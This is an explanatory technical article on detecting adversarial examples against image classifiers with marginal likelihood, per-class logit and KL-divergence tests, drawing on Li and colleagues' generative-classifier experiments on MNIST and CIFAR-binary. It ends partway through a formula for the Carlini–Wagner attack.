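# Detecting adversarial examples with likelihood, logits and KL divergence, and why likelihood can fail on natural images

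## What is an adversarial example, and why might likelihood reveal it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In image recognition, the change is usually too faint for a person to see. A defender can try to build a classifier that still labels such inputs correctly, or add a test that rejects suspicious inputs before anyone relies on the label. Likelihood is an obvious candidate for such a test. A generative model is a statistical model of how ordinary images arise, and it assigns a probability to every input. If tampering moves an image to where ordinary images almost never fall, that probability should be low. Whether it is low in practice depends on the images, the model and the attacker.

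Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for a tiny change to each that would turn the label into "ostrich". The change averaged about 0.0065 per pixel across 64 images, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly.

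Random noise does little harm to a classifier because the effects of changing individual pixels mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this for a linear classifier in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum over n pixel values, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.03, the increase is about 92 times that average, from a change that few people would notice. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to the same attack.

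The usual measure of perturbation size is this ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. One step of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004 on the 0–1 scale. Some papers count in those steps, so their ε = 8 is 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. Fixing ε defines the set of images the attacker can use. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied the worst image in that set in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Other measures include the L2 distance, which is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and L0, which counts the altered pixels. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks for all three in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and conceded that none of the measures matches human perception perfectly.

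### What the attacker knows and what the attacks optimise

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. For detection, the attacker's knowledge of the detector matters at least as much as their knowledge of the classifier. The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) separates attackers who know nothing about the detector from those who know it completely. Carlini and Wagner made the same distinction earlier in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), where they tried to break ten published detectors.

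A detector-unaware attacker tries only to fool the classifier. A detector-aware attacker also tries to evade the detector, and may accept a larger perturbation to do so. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works, and lists the lack of one as a severe flaw. Good results against a detector-unaware attacker are therefore only a first step in evaluating a detector.

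Five attacks recur in the experiments. All but the last need gradients of the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) or of the class scores.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, maximises a straight-line approximation to the classifier's loss within the ε limit.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), the main attack in Mądry and colleagues' work, maximises the loss itself within the same limit.
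- The momentum iterative method (MIM), from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, also maximises the loss, but accumulates past gradients so that the search is less likely to stall at a poor local maximum.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for any label other than the one the attacker wants.
- The boundary attack, from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, uses only the final label, and searches among images that already fool the classifier for one closer to the original.

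### Likelihood as a number

A generative model assigns a likelihood p(x) to each image x, where x is a list of pixel values. If the model treats each pixel value as one of 256 integers, p(x) is a probability. If it treats pixel values as continuous, p(x) is a density, or probability per unit of volume, which can exceed 1 and changes when the pixels are rescaled. These numbers are too extreme to work with directly, so people use the log-likelihood, log p(x).

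Bits per dimension adjusts for the size of the image:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

where D is the number of pixel values. Lower means more probable. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so 3 bits per dimension amounts to 9,216 bits, about 9,200, or a probability of 2 to the power −9,216. One can read this as a file size. An ideal compressor that used the model would need about 9,200 bits for that image, against 24,576 bits uncompressed. The division by D makes large differences look small: two images 0.1 bits per dimension apart are 307 bits apart, so the model makes one of them 2³⁰⁷ times as probable as the other.

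### Two kinds of classifier

Most image classifiers are discriminative. They model p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, and contain no account of how probable x was in the first place. A generative classifier models p(x, y), the probability of the image and the label together, and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x, y) over all the classes.

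Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and an ordinary photograph of a cat has log₂ p(x, cat) = −9,200 and log₂ p(x, dog) = −9,210. The gap of 10 bits makes "cat" about a thousand times as probable as "dog", so p(cat|x) is 99.9%. A strange image with −12,000 for cat and −12,010 for dog has the same gap, so its p(cat|x) is also 99.9%. A discriminative classifier provides only this percentage, but a generative one also lets the defender see that the second image is 2,800 bits less probable than the first.

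Logits are the class scores that the softmax function turns into percentages. In a discriminative classifier, adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output, so their absolute level has no fixed meaning. In a generative classifier, the logit for class y is log p(x, y), the log-likelihood of the input and label together. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) bases its detection tests on this difference. The tests reject an input if p(x) is low, if p(x, y) is low for the predicted label, or if the output percentages are unusual.

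### Models that supply likelihoods

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from those before it, row by row. The product of the probabilities it assigns to the image's actual pixel values is p(x), the image's exact likelihood under the model.

A normalizing flow such as Glow is an invertible function that turns an image x into a vector z with a simple density, usually Gaussian. The density of the image is the density of z times the Jacobian determinant, which corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes space near x. This density is also exact. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues trained versions of Glow for *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) that reached about 1 bit per dimension on MNIST and 3.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. They padded the images with zeros, so their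 figures are not strictly comparable with other people's, but the gap between digits and photographs is typical.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) starts from a short hidden code, which a network expands into an image. Computing p(x) would require averaging over every possible code, an integral that is intractable for a deep network, so training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. Li and colleagues' deep Bayes classifier is a VAE that includes the label. At test time, they estimate log p(x, y) by drawing, for each class, ten codes that plausibly fit the image and combining them in a weighted average (importance sampling).

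A diffusion model learns to turn pure noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. We can use it to estimate an image's log-likelihood by numerically solving a differential equation, or to compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

PixelCNN computes the exact value of p(x) under its own model, but that value can still be a very poor guide to which photographs are common. Bounds on the likelihood add another problem for detection. A bound may be tight for one image and loose for another, so a test cannot distinguish a loose bound from an improbable image.

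### The off-manifold conjecture

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. The later, related off-manifold conjecture starts from the fact that hardly any of the possible lists of 3,072 pixel values look like a photograph. It holds that the lists that do look like photographs are on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. A classifier learns from points on this surface, and its labels elsewhere are more or less arbitrary. An attacker who only tries to increase the loss will tend to leave the surface, and a model that has learned where the surface lies should give the result a low likelihood.

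*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) provides some direct evidence that likelihood can reveal adversarial examples. It trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, then attacked a separate classifier by changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The PixelCNN systematically assigned lower likelihoods to the attacked images, even though it had been trained without the classifier or any attacked images, and the paper used this finding to build a detector. But random noise also lowered the likelihood, and it did not reduce the classifier's accuracy as much. So a low likelihood shows that an image is unusual, but not necessarily that it was attacked.

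The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists several alternatives to the conjecture, including the view that adversarial examples fill large, high-dimensional regions instead of small pockets. The most direct challenge came from Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as "Adversarial Spheres". They replaced photographs with a problem in which the manifold is known exactly. The data are points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point lies on.

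Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. They then ran an attack that moved points only along their own sphere, so each point stayed on the manifold and kept its correct label. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. That is very close, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Because the true density is the same everywhere on the sphere, a test of the true p(x) could not distinguish the misclassified points from the others.

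They also proved why this happens. Almost all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any equator one cares to draw. Gather a classifier's errors into a single cap around one pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them farthest from everything else, and even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator, where most points are. If μ is the error rate and n the number of dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about

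Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. In 500 dimensions an error rate of 1% gives about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives only about 0.23. On the spheres, then, the only way to push errors farther off is to make vastly fewer of them. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples there carry no special mark for a detector to find.

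The paper's attack found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, though it may have missed some. A simpler network with unlimited training data learned the boundary perfectly and had no adversarial examples. On MNIST, the bound does not seem to be what limits robustness. The paper describes a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59, while a real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone would have allowed that network to be much more robust.

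Fetaya and colleagues raised two objections that apply to generative classifiers in particular. First, a detector uses the density that the model assigns, and an attack may lower that density while leaving the true density unchanged. If the model's p(x, y) falls for the correct class without rising for another, the total falls below the threshold and the test detects the attack. Second, the two spheres do not overlap, so a joint model that makes mistakes on them is infinitely far from the true distribution, as measured by KL divergence. The spheres example therefore does not show what happens with a model that is nearly right.

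Li and colleagues add that the attack along the sphere is a threat mainly when the detector and the classifier are separate models. The classifier can then be wrong at a point that the detector correctly does not flag. A generative classifier uses one p(x, y) for both detection and classification, and if it is accurate, a point on the inner sphere has no density under the label "outer". This is a fair reply, but it assumes that the classifier is accurate, which is the point in question. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) has a similar gap. It argues that once a model captures the invariances of the data, adversarial examples can exist only in low-density regions. For spheres the relevant invariance is rotation, but nobody can list all the invariances of photographs. The spheres show that the conjecture does not hold in general, but experiments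 are needed to test whether it holds for digits and photographs.

### Detection rate and false-positive rate

A likelihood test needs a threshold, which is judged by its detection rate, the share of successful adversarial examples the test rejects, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs it rejects. Both rates are needed because a test can reach a 100% detection rate by rejecting every input, or a false-positive rate of zero by rejecting none. Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other, which is why the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes reporting the whole curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gives the example of an MNIST detector that misses at most 5% of attacks but may reject up to 20% of clean digits.

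A common solution is to fix the false-positive rate and then compare detection rates. Li and colleagues set their thresholds so that 5% of clean training images fail the test (the share among new images may differ somewhat). *Beyond AUROC* (2026) still uses this convention for a quite different kind of detector, which tests for prompts designed to bypass a language model's safeguards, and reports results at 5% and at a stricter 1%. When attacks are rare, even a 5% false-positive rate can mean that most rejected inputs are clean. If one input in a thousand is adversarial and the test detects 95% of attacks, then among 100,000 inputs it rejects 95 adversarial images and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the rejected images are adversarial.

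The detection rate also leaves out the attacks that failed to fool the classifier. To see what an attacker gains overall, one needs the undetected success rate, the share of all attacked inputs that are both misclassified and accepted:

undetected success rate = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − detection rate)

with accuracy measured on the attacked inputs. A classifier that still labels 40% of them correctly, with a test that rejects 90% of the rest, lets through 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. A classifier with no accuracy left under attack would need a detection rate of 94% to do as well.

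## How do the marginal, logit and KL tests decide what to reject?

The three tests add almost no computation because they reuse numbers that the deep Bayes classifier already produces when it labels an input. What they can detect therefore depends on how the classifier produces those numbers.

### From an image to a label

Naive Bayes, the simplest generative classifier, treats pixels as independent of one another within each class. This describes handwriting poorly, because when a 7 slants to the left, dozens of pixels change together. Li and colleagues instead used a latent-variable model, in which every image has a hidden code z. The code is a list of 64 numbers for an MNIST digit and 128 for a photograph in CIFAR-binary, the two-class task of telling airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. A digit's code might record its slant and stroke thickness, although nobody assigns these meanings in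 advance. The model treats the pixels as independent given the code, but because they all depend on the same code, they vary together across the class.

The model's two main parts are neural networks. The encoder, q(z|x, y), takes an image and a label and returns a Gaussian distribution over the codes that could have produced that image. The decoder turns a code back into an image. The log-likelihood, log p(x|z), is a constant minus a multiple of the sum of squared pixel differences between the decoder's image and the input image. The model therefore gives an image low probability mainly when the decoder cannot reproduce it closely from a plausible code.

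During training, the encoder proposes a code z for each training image x with its label y, and the training algorithm adjusts both networks to raise the average of

log [ p(x, z, y) / q(z|x, y) ]

The numerator is large when the code is plausible and decodes to something close to x. Dividing by q penalises the encoder for always producing the same narrow set of codes. VAE training maximises this average, which is a lower bound on log p(x, y).

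At test time the label is unknown, so for each class c the classifier draws K = 10 codes from the encoder as if c were the right label, and computes

log p(x, c) ≈ log [ (1/K) × Σ p(x, zₖ, c) / q(zₖ|x, c) ]

where the sum runs over the ten codes. An MNIST digit thus takes 100 codes, ten for each of the ten classes. Each ratio in the sum is an importance weight. Dividing by q corrects for the encoder's preferences, since a code that the encoder proposes often should count for less each time it appears. The softmax function then turns the ten estimates into percentages, and the highest one supplies the label.

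*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) proved that the average of the weights is an unbiased estimate, that its logarithm is on average a lower bound on the true log-likelihood, and that drawing more codes never loosens the bound. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, writes these bounds as L₁ ≤ L_K ≤ log p(x), where L₁ is the ordinary VAE training bound and L_K is the bound with K codes.

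Suppose nine of the ten codes have a log-weight of −140 and one has −130. The average of the logarithms, which corresponds to the ordinary training bound, is −139. The logarithm of the average weight is −132.3, because the one good code has about 22,000 times the weight of each of the others. A code that explains the image badly therefore lowers the estimate only slightly, as long as another explains it well. The estimate still depends on which codes the encoder draws, so the same image can get slightly different scores on different runs. The bound can also be looser for one class than for another, which can affect the label as well as the detection tests.

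### Seven versions of the model

Li and colleagues built seven versions, which differ in how they relate the image x, the code z and the label y. The first letter of each name is G for generative or D for discriminative. The second is F for fully connected or B for bottleneck. In a fully connected model, all three variables are directly related. In a bottleneck model, the image and the label are related only through the code, so the code has to carry information about the class. The last letter is the variable the model starts from.

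| Version | How it breaks up p(x, z, y) | Tests that apply |
|---|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z, y) | marginal, logit, KL |
| GFY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z, y) | marginal, logit, KL |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) | marginal, logit, KL |
| GBY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) | marginal, logit, KL |
| DFZ | p(z) p(x\|z) p(y\|x, z) | marginal, logit, KL |
| DFX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|x, z) | KL only |
| DBX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z) | KL only |

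DFX and DBX take the image as given and don't model its probability. The p(x) in their formulas is the true distribution of images, which is unknown. They can still compute class probabilities because p(x) is the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule, but they have no estimate of p(x) or p(x, y) for a likelihood test to use.

DFZ is an intermediate case. It learns to generate images from codes, so it has an estimate of p(x), but it predicts the label with a network that takes the image as a direct input. The softmax removes p(x) from the class probabilities, while the marginal and logit tests still use it. DFZ can therefore be easy to fool and still provide information that helps detect adversarial examples.

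### Marginal detection

The marginal test rejects an input that is improbable under the model as a whole, whatever its label:

reject x if −log p(x) > δ, where δ = d + ασ

Here d is the mean of −log p(x) over the training images, σ is its standard deviation, and α controls how strict the test is. All three tests use natural logarithms, so the scores are in nats. If the scores followed a bell curve, α = 1.64 would reject 5% of clean images. Real scores may not, so the defender has to adjust α until the test rejects the desired share of clean images. For a test with a single threshold and a 5% target, this means setting the threshold at the score that 95% of clean images stay below.

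Suppose the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 10 and α is 1.65, which puts the threshold at 116.5. An image arrives with logits of −130 for cat and −128 for dog. The softmax depends only on the gap of 2, so

p(dog|x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

The classifier says "dog" with 88% confidence. To get p(x), one adds the two joint probabilities:

−log p(x) = 128 − log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 127.9

This is well above 116.5, so the marginal test rejects the image. Suppose a second image has logits that are both 30 higher, at −100 and −98. The classifier still labels it "dog" with 88% confidence, but −log p(x) is now about 97.9, slightly below the average for training images, so the test accepts it. The second image is about 10¹³ times as probable as the first, even though the classifier's percentages are the same for both.

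Adding the same amount to every logit for an input leaves the class probabilities unchanged, which *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) calls an extra degree of freedom. Ordinary classifier training scores only those probabilities, so it doesn't make the overall level of the logits track p(x). *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) proposed treating an ordinary network's logits as log p(x, y) up to an unknown constant. Under that interpretation, shifting all the logits for an input does change log p(x).

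*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues) gives an example of two images that a discriminative classifier splits fairly evenly between cat and dog. A generative classifier's densities show that one image fits both classes (6.3 for cat and 6.1 for dog) and the other fits neither (0.014 and 0.017).

The marginal test rejects an input only when −log p(x) is above a threshold, so an image with an unusually high likelihood always passes. Li and colleagues suggested adding a second threshold to reject inputs with suspiciously high likelihood, but left this to future work. Mackowiak and colleagues used thresholds on both sides.

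### Logit detection

The logit test uses the joint probability of the image and its predicted label ŷ, with a separate threshold for each class:

reject x if −log p(x, ŷ) > δ for class ŷ, where δ for class c = d_c + ασ_c

The mean d_c and standard deviation σ_c come from −log p(x, c) over the training images of class c.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that a generative classifier labels it "dog". This means that p(x, dog) is higher than p(x, cat). If the photograph still looks like an ordinary cat, a perfect model gives it a high p(x, cat), so it can label the photograph "dog" only if p(x, dog) is high too, which means the image really is ambiguous. Otherwise, both values must be low, and the logit for "dog" will be far below what is normal for photographs of dogs. Li and colleagues inferred that a test on the logits can detect an attack even after it has fooled the classifier.

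Each class needs its own threshold because some classes are easier to model than others. A handwritten 1 is simpler than an 8, so a decoder can probably reproduce it more closely. Suppose the 1s have a mean score of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, and the 8s have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 8. With α = 1.65, the thresholds are about 88 for a 1 and 123 for an 8. If all classes shared a threshold of 116.5, an altered image that the classifier labels "1" with a score of 100 would pass, although its score is four standard deviations worse than the mean for 1s.

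If the same α applies to every class, as the formula suggests, the false-positive rate can be 5% overall but higher for some classes and lower for others. A defender can avoid this by calibrating each class separately. *Learning to Verify* (2026) does this for a different kind of detector, one that measures how little probability a second network gives to the classifier's chosen label. It uses clean images to set a threshold for each predicted class, with a target false-positive rate of about 5%, and applies one global threshold to any class with fewer than 20 such images.

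The scores themselves hardly differ from those of the marginal test when the label comes from the generative classifier. By the definition of conditional probability,

−log p(x, ŷ) = −log p(x) − log p(ŷ|x)

The predicted class has the largest share of the probability, which is at least 1/C when there are C classes. The last term therefore adds at most log C, which is 0.69 nats for two classes and 2.3 for ten. For the image with logits of −130 and −128, the logit score is 128.0 and the marginal score is 127.9. In this setting the logit test is nearly the marginal test with a threshold for each class, which helps explain why the two had similar detection rates on CIFAR-binary in most of Li and colleagues' experiments.

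The marginal and logit scores can differ greatly if the label comes from outside the generative model. Suppose a separate classifier labels an image "cat", but the generative model gives −130 for cat and −100 for dog. The marginal score is 100, so the marginal test accepts the image. The logit score for "cat" is 130, so if the threshold for cats is near 116.5, the logit test rejects the image because it doesn't fit the label, even though the image itself is ordinary.

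### KL detection

The KL test ignores likelihood and examines only the percentages that the classifier outputs. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each class c, the defender averages the output probabilities over all the training images of that class, which gives a typical output p_c. The score of a new image x with predicted class c is

KL = Σ p_c(i) × log [ p_c(i) / p(i|x) ]

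where i runs over the classes. The test rejects the image if its score is more than α standard deviations above the mean score for the training images of class c.

In a two-class problem, the typical output for the predicted class might be (0.95, 0.05). An output that matches it exactly scores zero. The table compares three other outputs and includes total variation, a distance that Li and colleagues mention as an alternative. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

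| Output for the image | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.15 | 0.049 |
| (1 − 10⁻¹², 10⁻¹²) | 1.18 | 0.050 |

With a threshold of 0.3 nats, the KL test would reject the first output as under-confident and the third as over-confident, and accept the second. The third output's large divergence comes from the second class. The average probability of that class is 5%, so an output that assigns it a probability of 10⁻¹² adds 0.05 × log(0.05 / 10⁻¹²), or about 1.23 nats, while the first class subtracts only 0.05. Each further tenfold drop in the second class's probability adds another 0.115 nats. Total variation cannot detect this over-confidence, because no output can be more than 0.05 away from the average in the confident direction.

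How strongly the KL test reacts to over-confidence depends on the class average. If the average were (0.999, 0.001), the one-in-a-trillion output would score only 0.02 nats, while an output of (0.6, 0.4) would score 0.50. When a classifier is very accurate and confident, the test therefore reacts mainly to outputs that are less confident than usual. The order of the two distributions in the formula also matters. With an average of (0.95, 0.05), swapping them would lower the one-in-a-trillion output's score from 1.18 nats to about 0.05.

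The KL test works for any classifier that outputs probabilities, including DFX, DBX and the Bayesian neural network that Li and colleagues trained for comparison. Because it uses only those probabilities, it cannot detect an image that is merely improbable. If the average output for dogs is 95% dog, the image with logits of −130 and −128 has a KL score of only 0.03, the same as the image with logits of −100 and −98.

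### The three tests on two rings

Li and colleagues compared the tests on a problem simple enough to draw. They sampled 2,000 points in a plane, scattered closely around two rings that cross, with one class for each ring. Their generative classifier gives a point a Gaussian density centred on the nearest point of the ring:

log p(x|ring) = constant − (distance to the ring)² / 2s²

where s is the amount of scatter. They set the thresholds so that 10% of the training points fail each test, twice the rate in their experiments on images.

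The marginal test accepts a band around each ring and rejects everything else, including the empty space inside the rings. Since about 10% of the points lie more than 1.64s from their own ring, the band extends roughly that far on each side. To draw the region for the logit test, the researchers assigned one label to every point in the plane. The test accepts only the band around that label's ring and rejects points on the other ring, even though they are ordinary data.

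The regions for KL divergence and total variation do not follow the rings. Consider a point 10s from one ring and 11s from the other. Its log-density is 50 nats below the maximum for the nearer ring, so the marginal test rejects it. But its log-densities under the two rings differ by (121 − 100) / 2 = 10.5 nats, so the classifier assigns it to the nearer ring with 99.997% confidence. A test that uses only the class probabilities may well accept it.

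A point where the rings cross lies on both of them, so its density is high and the marginal test accepts it, as does the logit test with either label. Total variation rejects it because the output is close to 50–50. KL divergence was less successful with uncertain points in this example, probably because some of the 10% of training points it rejects are over-confident, which leaves fewer rejections for the uncertain ones.

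Together, the tests reject points that are far from the data and points that are ambiguous, but running all three raises the false-positive rate. If each test rejects 5% of clean images, the combination rejects between 5% and 15%, depending on how many images are rejected by more than one test. To keep the total at 5%, the defender would have to loosen the individual thresholds, and each test would then detect fewer attacks.

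### One model for the classifier and the detector

A separate detector, such as PixelDefend's PixelCNN, may rely on different features of the image than the classifier does. An attacker can then change the features that determine the label while barely changing those that determine the likelihood. Li and colleagues therefore favour a single model for p(x, y), which also saves computation because the classifier has to estimate every logit anyway.

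The argument for these tests assumes that the model's p(x, y) closely matches the true distribution of images and labels. Suppose the logit test accepts an image with the label "dog". Its p(x, dog) must then be reasonably high, and because the model matches the data, the image must be close to real images of dogs. Either it shows a dog, or it is also close to images of another class, in which case it is ambiguous and the KL or total variation test should reject it. An attacker would therefore be unable to find an image that is clearly a cat, gets the label "dog" and passes the tests.

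Training does not guarantee such a match. It raises the average likelihood of the training images but does little to constrain the model's values for images that never occur in the data, and an attacker can search among those images. In their slides presenting the work, Li and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes (when you have a good generative model)".

When the classifier and the tests share a model, a single error can affect both. Suppose an altered photograph of a cat should have a log p(x, dog) of −140, but the model mistakenly gives it −105, with −110 for cat. The classifier then labels the image "dog" with 99.3% confidence. The marginal and logit scores are both about 105, below a threshold of 116.5, and if the average output is 95% dog, the KL score is only 0.06. The image therefore passes all three tests with the wrong label. A detector trained separately might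 not have made the same mistake about this image. The argument for sharing a model leaves out this possible advantage of separate models.

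## How well did the three tests work on digits and on photographs?

On handwritten digits, the marginal and logit tests rejected most of the strong attacks that had fooled the classifier. On photographs, these two tests rejected attacked images hardly more often than clean ones. The KL test's detection rate ranged from almost zero to 100%, depending on the attack and the classifier.

In these results, the attacker does not know about the detector but, in the main experiments, does have the classifier's weights and gradients. Li and colleagues ran the attacks with CleverHans, a public software library, and set each threshold so that the test rejected 5% of clean training images. They tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.5 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.2 on photographs. A change of 0.3 is obvious on a digit, and a change of 0.1 is visible on a photograph.

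The attacks on MNIST covered all 10,000 test digits. The tests on photographs used only two classes of CIFAR-10. With all ten classes, the generative classifiers GFZ and GFY labelled fewer than half of the clean test images correctly, too few to make attacking them worthwhile. A PixelCNN++ with much deeper networks reached 72.4% accuracy, and VGG16, an ordinary discriminative classifier, reached 93.6%.

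In CIFAR-binary, the models had to tell airplanes from frogs. Their accuracy on the 2,000 clean test images ranged from 89.4% for GBZ to 97.0% for the Bayesian neural network. Li and colleagues then attacked only the 1,577 images that every model had labelled correctly. This gives all the models the same starting point, but it leaves out the harder photographs. The task is also much easier than sorting images into ten classes.

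### Detection rates on the two tasks

The table shows some of the results. The last three columns give detection rates, and only the KL test applies to DFX.

| Task and attack | Classifier | Accuracy under attack | Marginal | Logit | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.3 | GFZ | 7.7% | 91.4% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| | GBZ | 32.5% | 84.4% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| | DFX | 0.0% | – | – | 13.3% |
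| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner, c = 10 | GFZ | 28.6% | 11.7% | 25.3% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-binary, PGD, ε = 0.1 | GFZ | 21.7% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 44.0% |
| | GBZ | 67.4% | 14.3% | 17.0% | 37.1% |
| | DFX | 0.0% | – | – | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-binary, Carlini–Wagner, c = 10 | GFZ | 76.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 25.6% |

Under PGD, the marginal test's detection rate on GFZ fell from 91.4% on digits to 7.8% on photographs. Rejecting 5% of inputs at random would give a detection rate of 5%, so 7.8% is little better than chance.

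Even that small margin is uncertain. Li and colleagues gave no false-positive rate for clean test images, and a model often fits its training images better than new ones. If 8% of clean test images failed the marginal test, a detection rate of 7.8% would mean that the test flagged adversarial images no more often than clean ones. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), which evaluates a different kind of detector, avoids this problem by measuring false positives on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

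The detection rate was even lower for the Carlini–Wagner attack on photographs. At c = 10, the attack fooled GFZ on roughly 370 of the 1,577 images, and the marginal test rejected only 2.6% of those, or about 10. Rejecting 5% at random would have caught 18 or 19. One possible reason is that the attack used only photographs that every model had labelled correctly, and these may have been more typical than the training images to begin with.

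The logit test was usually a little better than the marginal test on digits, especially for small perturbations. Against PGD at ε = 0.1, it detected 55.8% of the successful attacks on GFZ, while the marginal test detected 43.2%. The two tests give each image nearly equal scores, so most of this advantage probably comes from the logit test's separate threshold for each digit. On photographs, the two tests rarely differed by more than a few percentage points.

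### Larger perturbations fool the classifier but fail the marginal test

As ε grows, an attack goes from seldom changing the label to nearly always changing it, but the image also becomes improbable and so easier to detect. Detection rates alone therefore do not show which ε is best for the attacker. The next table gives the undetected success rate, which combines both effects, for PGD attacks on GFZ's digits.

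| ε | Accuracy | Marginal detection | Undetected by marginal test | KL detection | Undetected by KL test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.7% | 43.2% | 7.6% | 90.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 37.7% | 71.8% | 17.6% | 92.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 7.7% | 91.4% | 7.9% | 90.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.4 | 1.2% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 90.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 10.3% |

Against the marginal test, the attacker does best at ε = 0.2, where 17.6% of attacked digits are both misclassified and accepted. This means that ε = 0.3, where the detection rate is 91.4%, is not the hardest case for this test. The size of the perturbation barely affects the KL test, so the attacker does steadily better as ε rises. The two tests complement each other on digits because the KL test is much better at 0.1 and 0.2, while the marginal test is better from 0.3 upwards.

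On photographs, the marginal test starts to work only when the distortion is very large. For GFZ under PGD, it detected 5.6% of the successful attacks at ε = 0.05, 7.8% at 0.1 and 32.9% at 0.2. At ε = 0.1, 78.3% of attacks succeeded and the test missed 92.2% of those, so 72% of all attacks succeeded undetected. With the KL test, this fell to 44%.

At the largest ε, 0.2, detection also depended on the type of attack. The marginal test detected 99.3% of successful FGSM attacks on GFZ with photographs but only 32.9% of successful PGD attacks. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε in one step. PGD takes many small steps and can leave some pixels closer to their original values, so it probably adds less to the squared pixel differences that determine the likelihood. Li and colleagues called the CIFAR-binary detection results "less satisfactory" and attributed them to the use of squared error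 to model photographs.

### Why the KL test detects Carlini–Wagner attacks on digits

With GFZ on digits at c = 10, the KL test detected 95.3% of successful Carlini–Wagner attacks, while the marginal test detected 11.7%. The detection rates differ this much because of where the attack stops.

The attack minimises the squared L2 distance from the original image plus c times a penalty. When c is small, the attack puts more weight on staying close to the original, and when c is large, on changing the label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* defines the penalty as

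max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of the wrong class the attacker wants, −κ)

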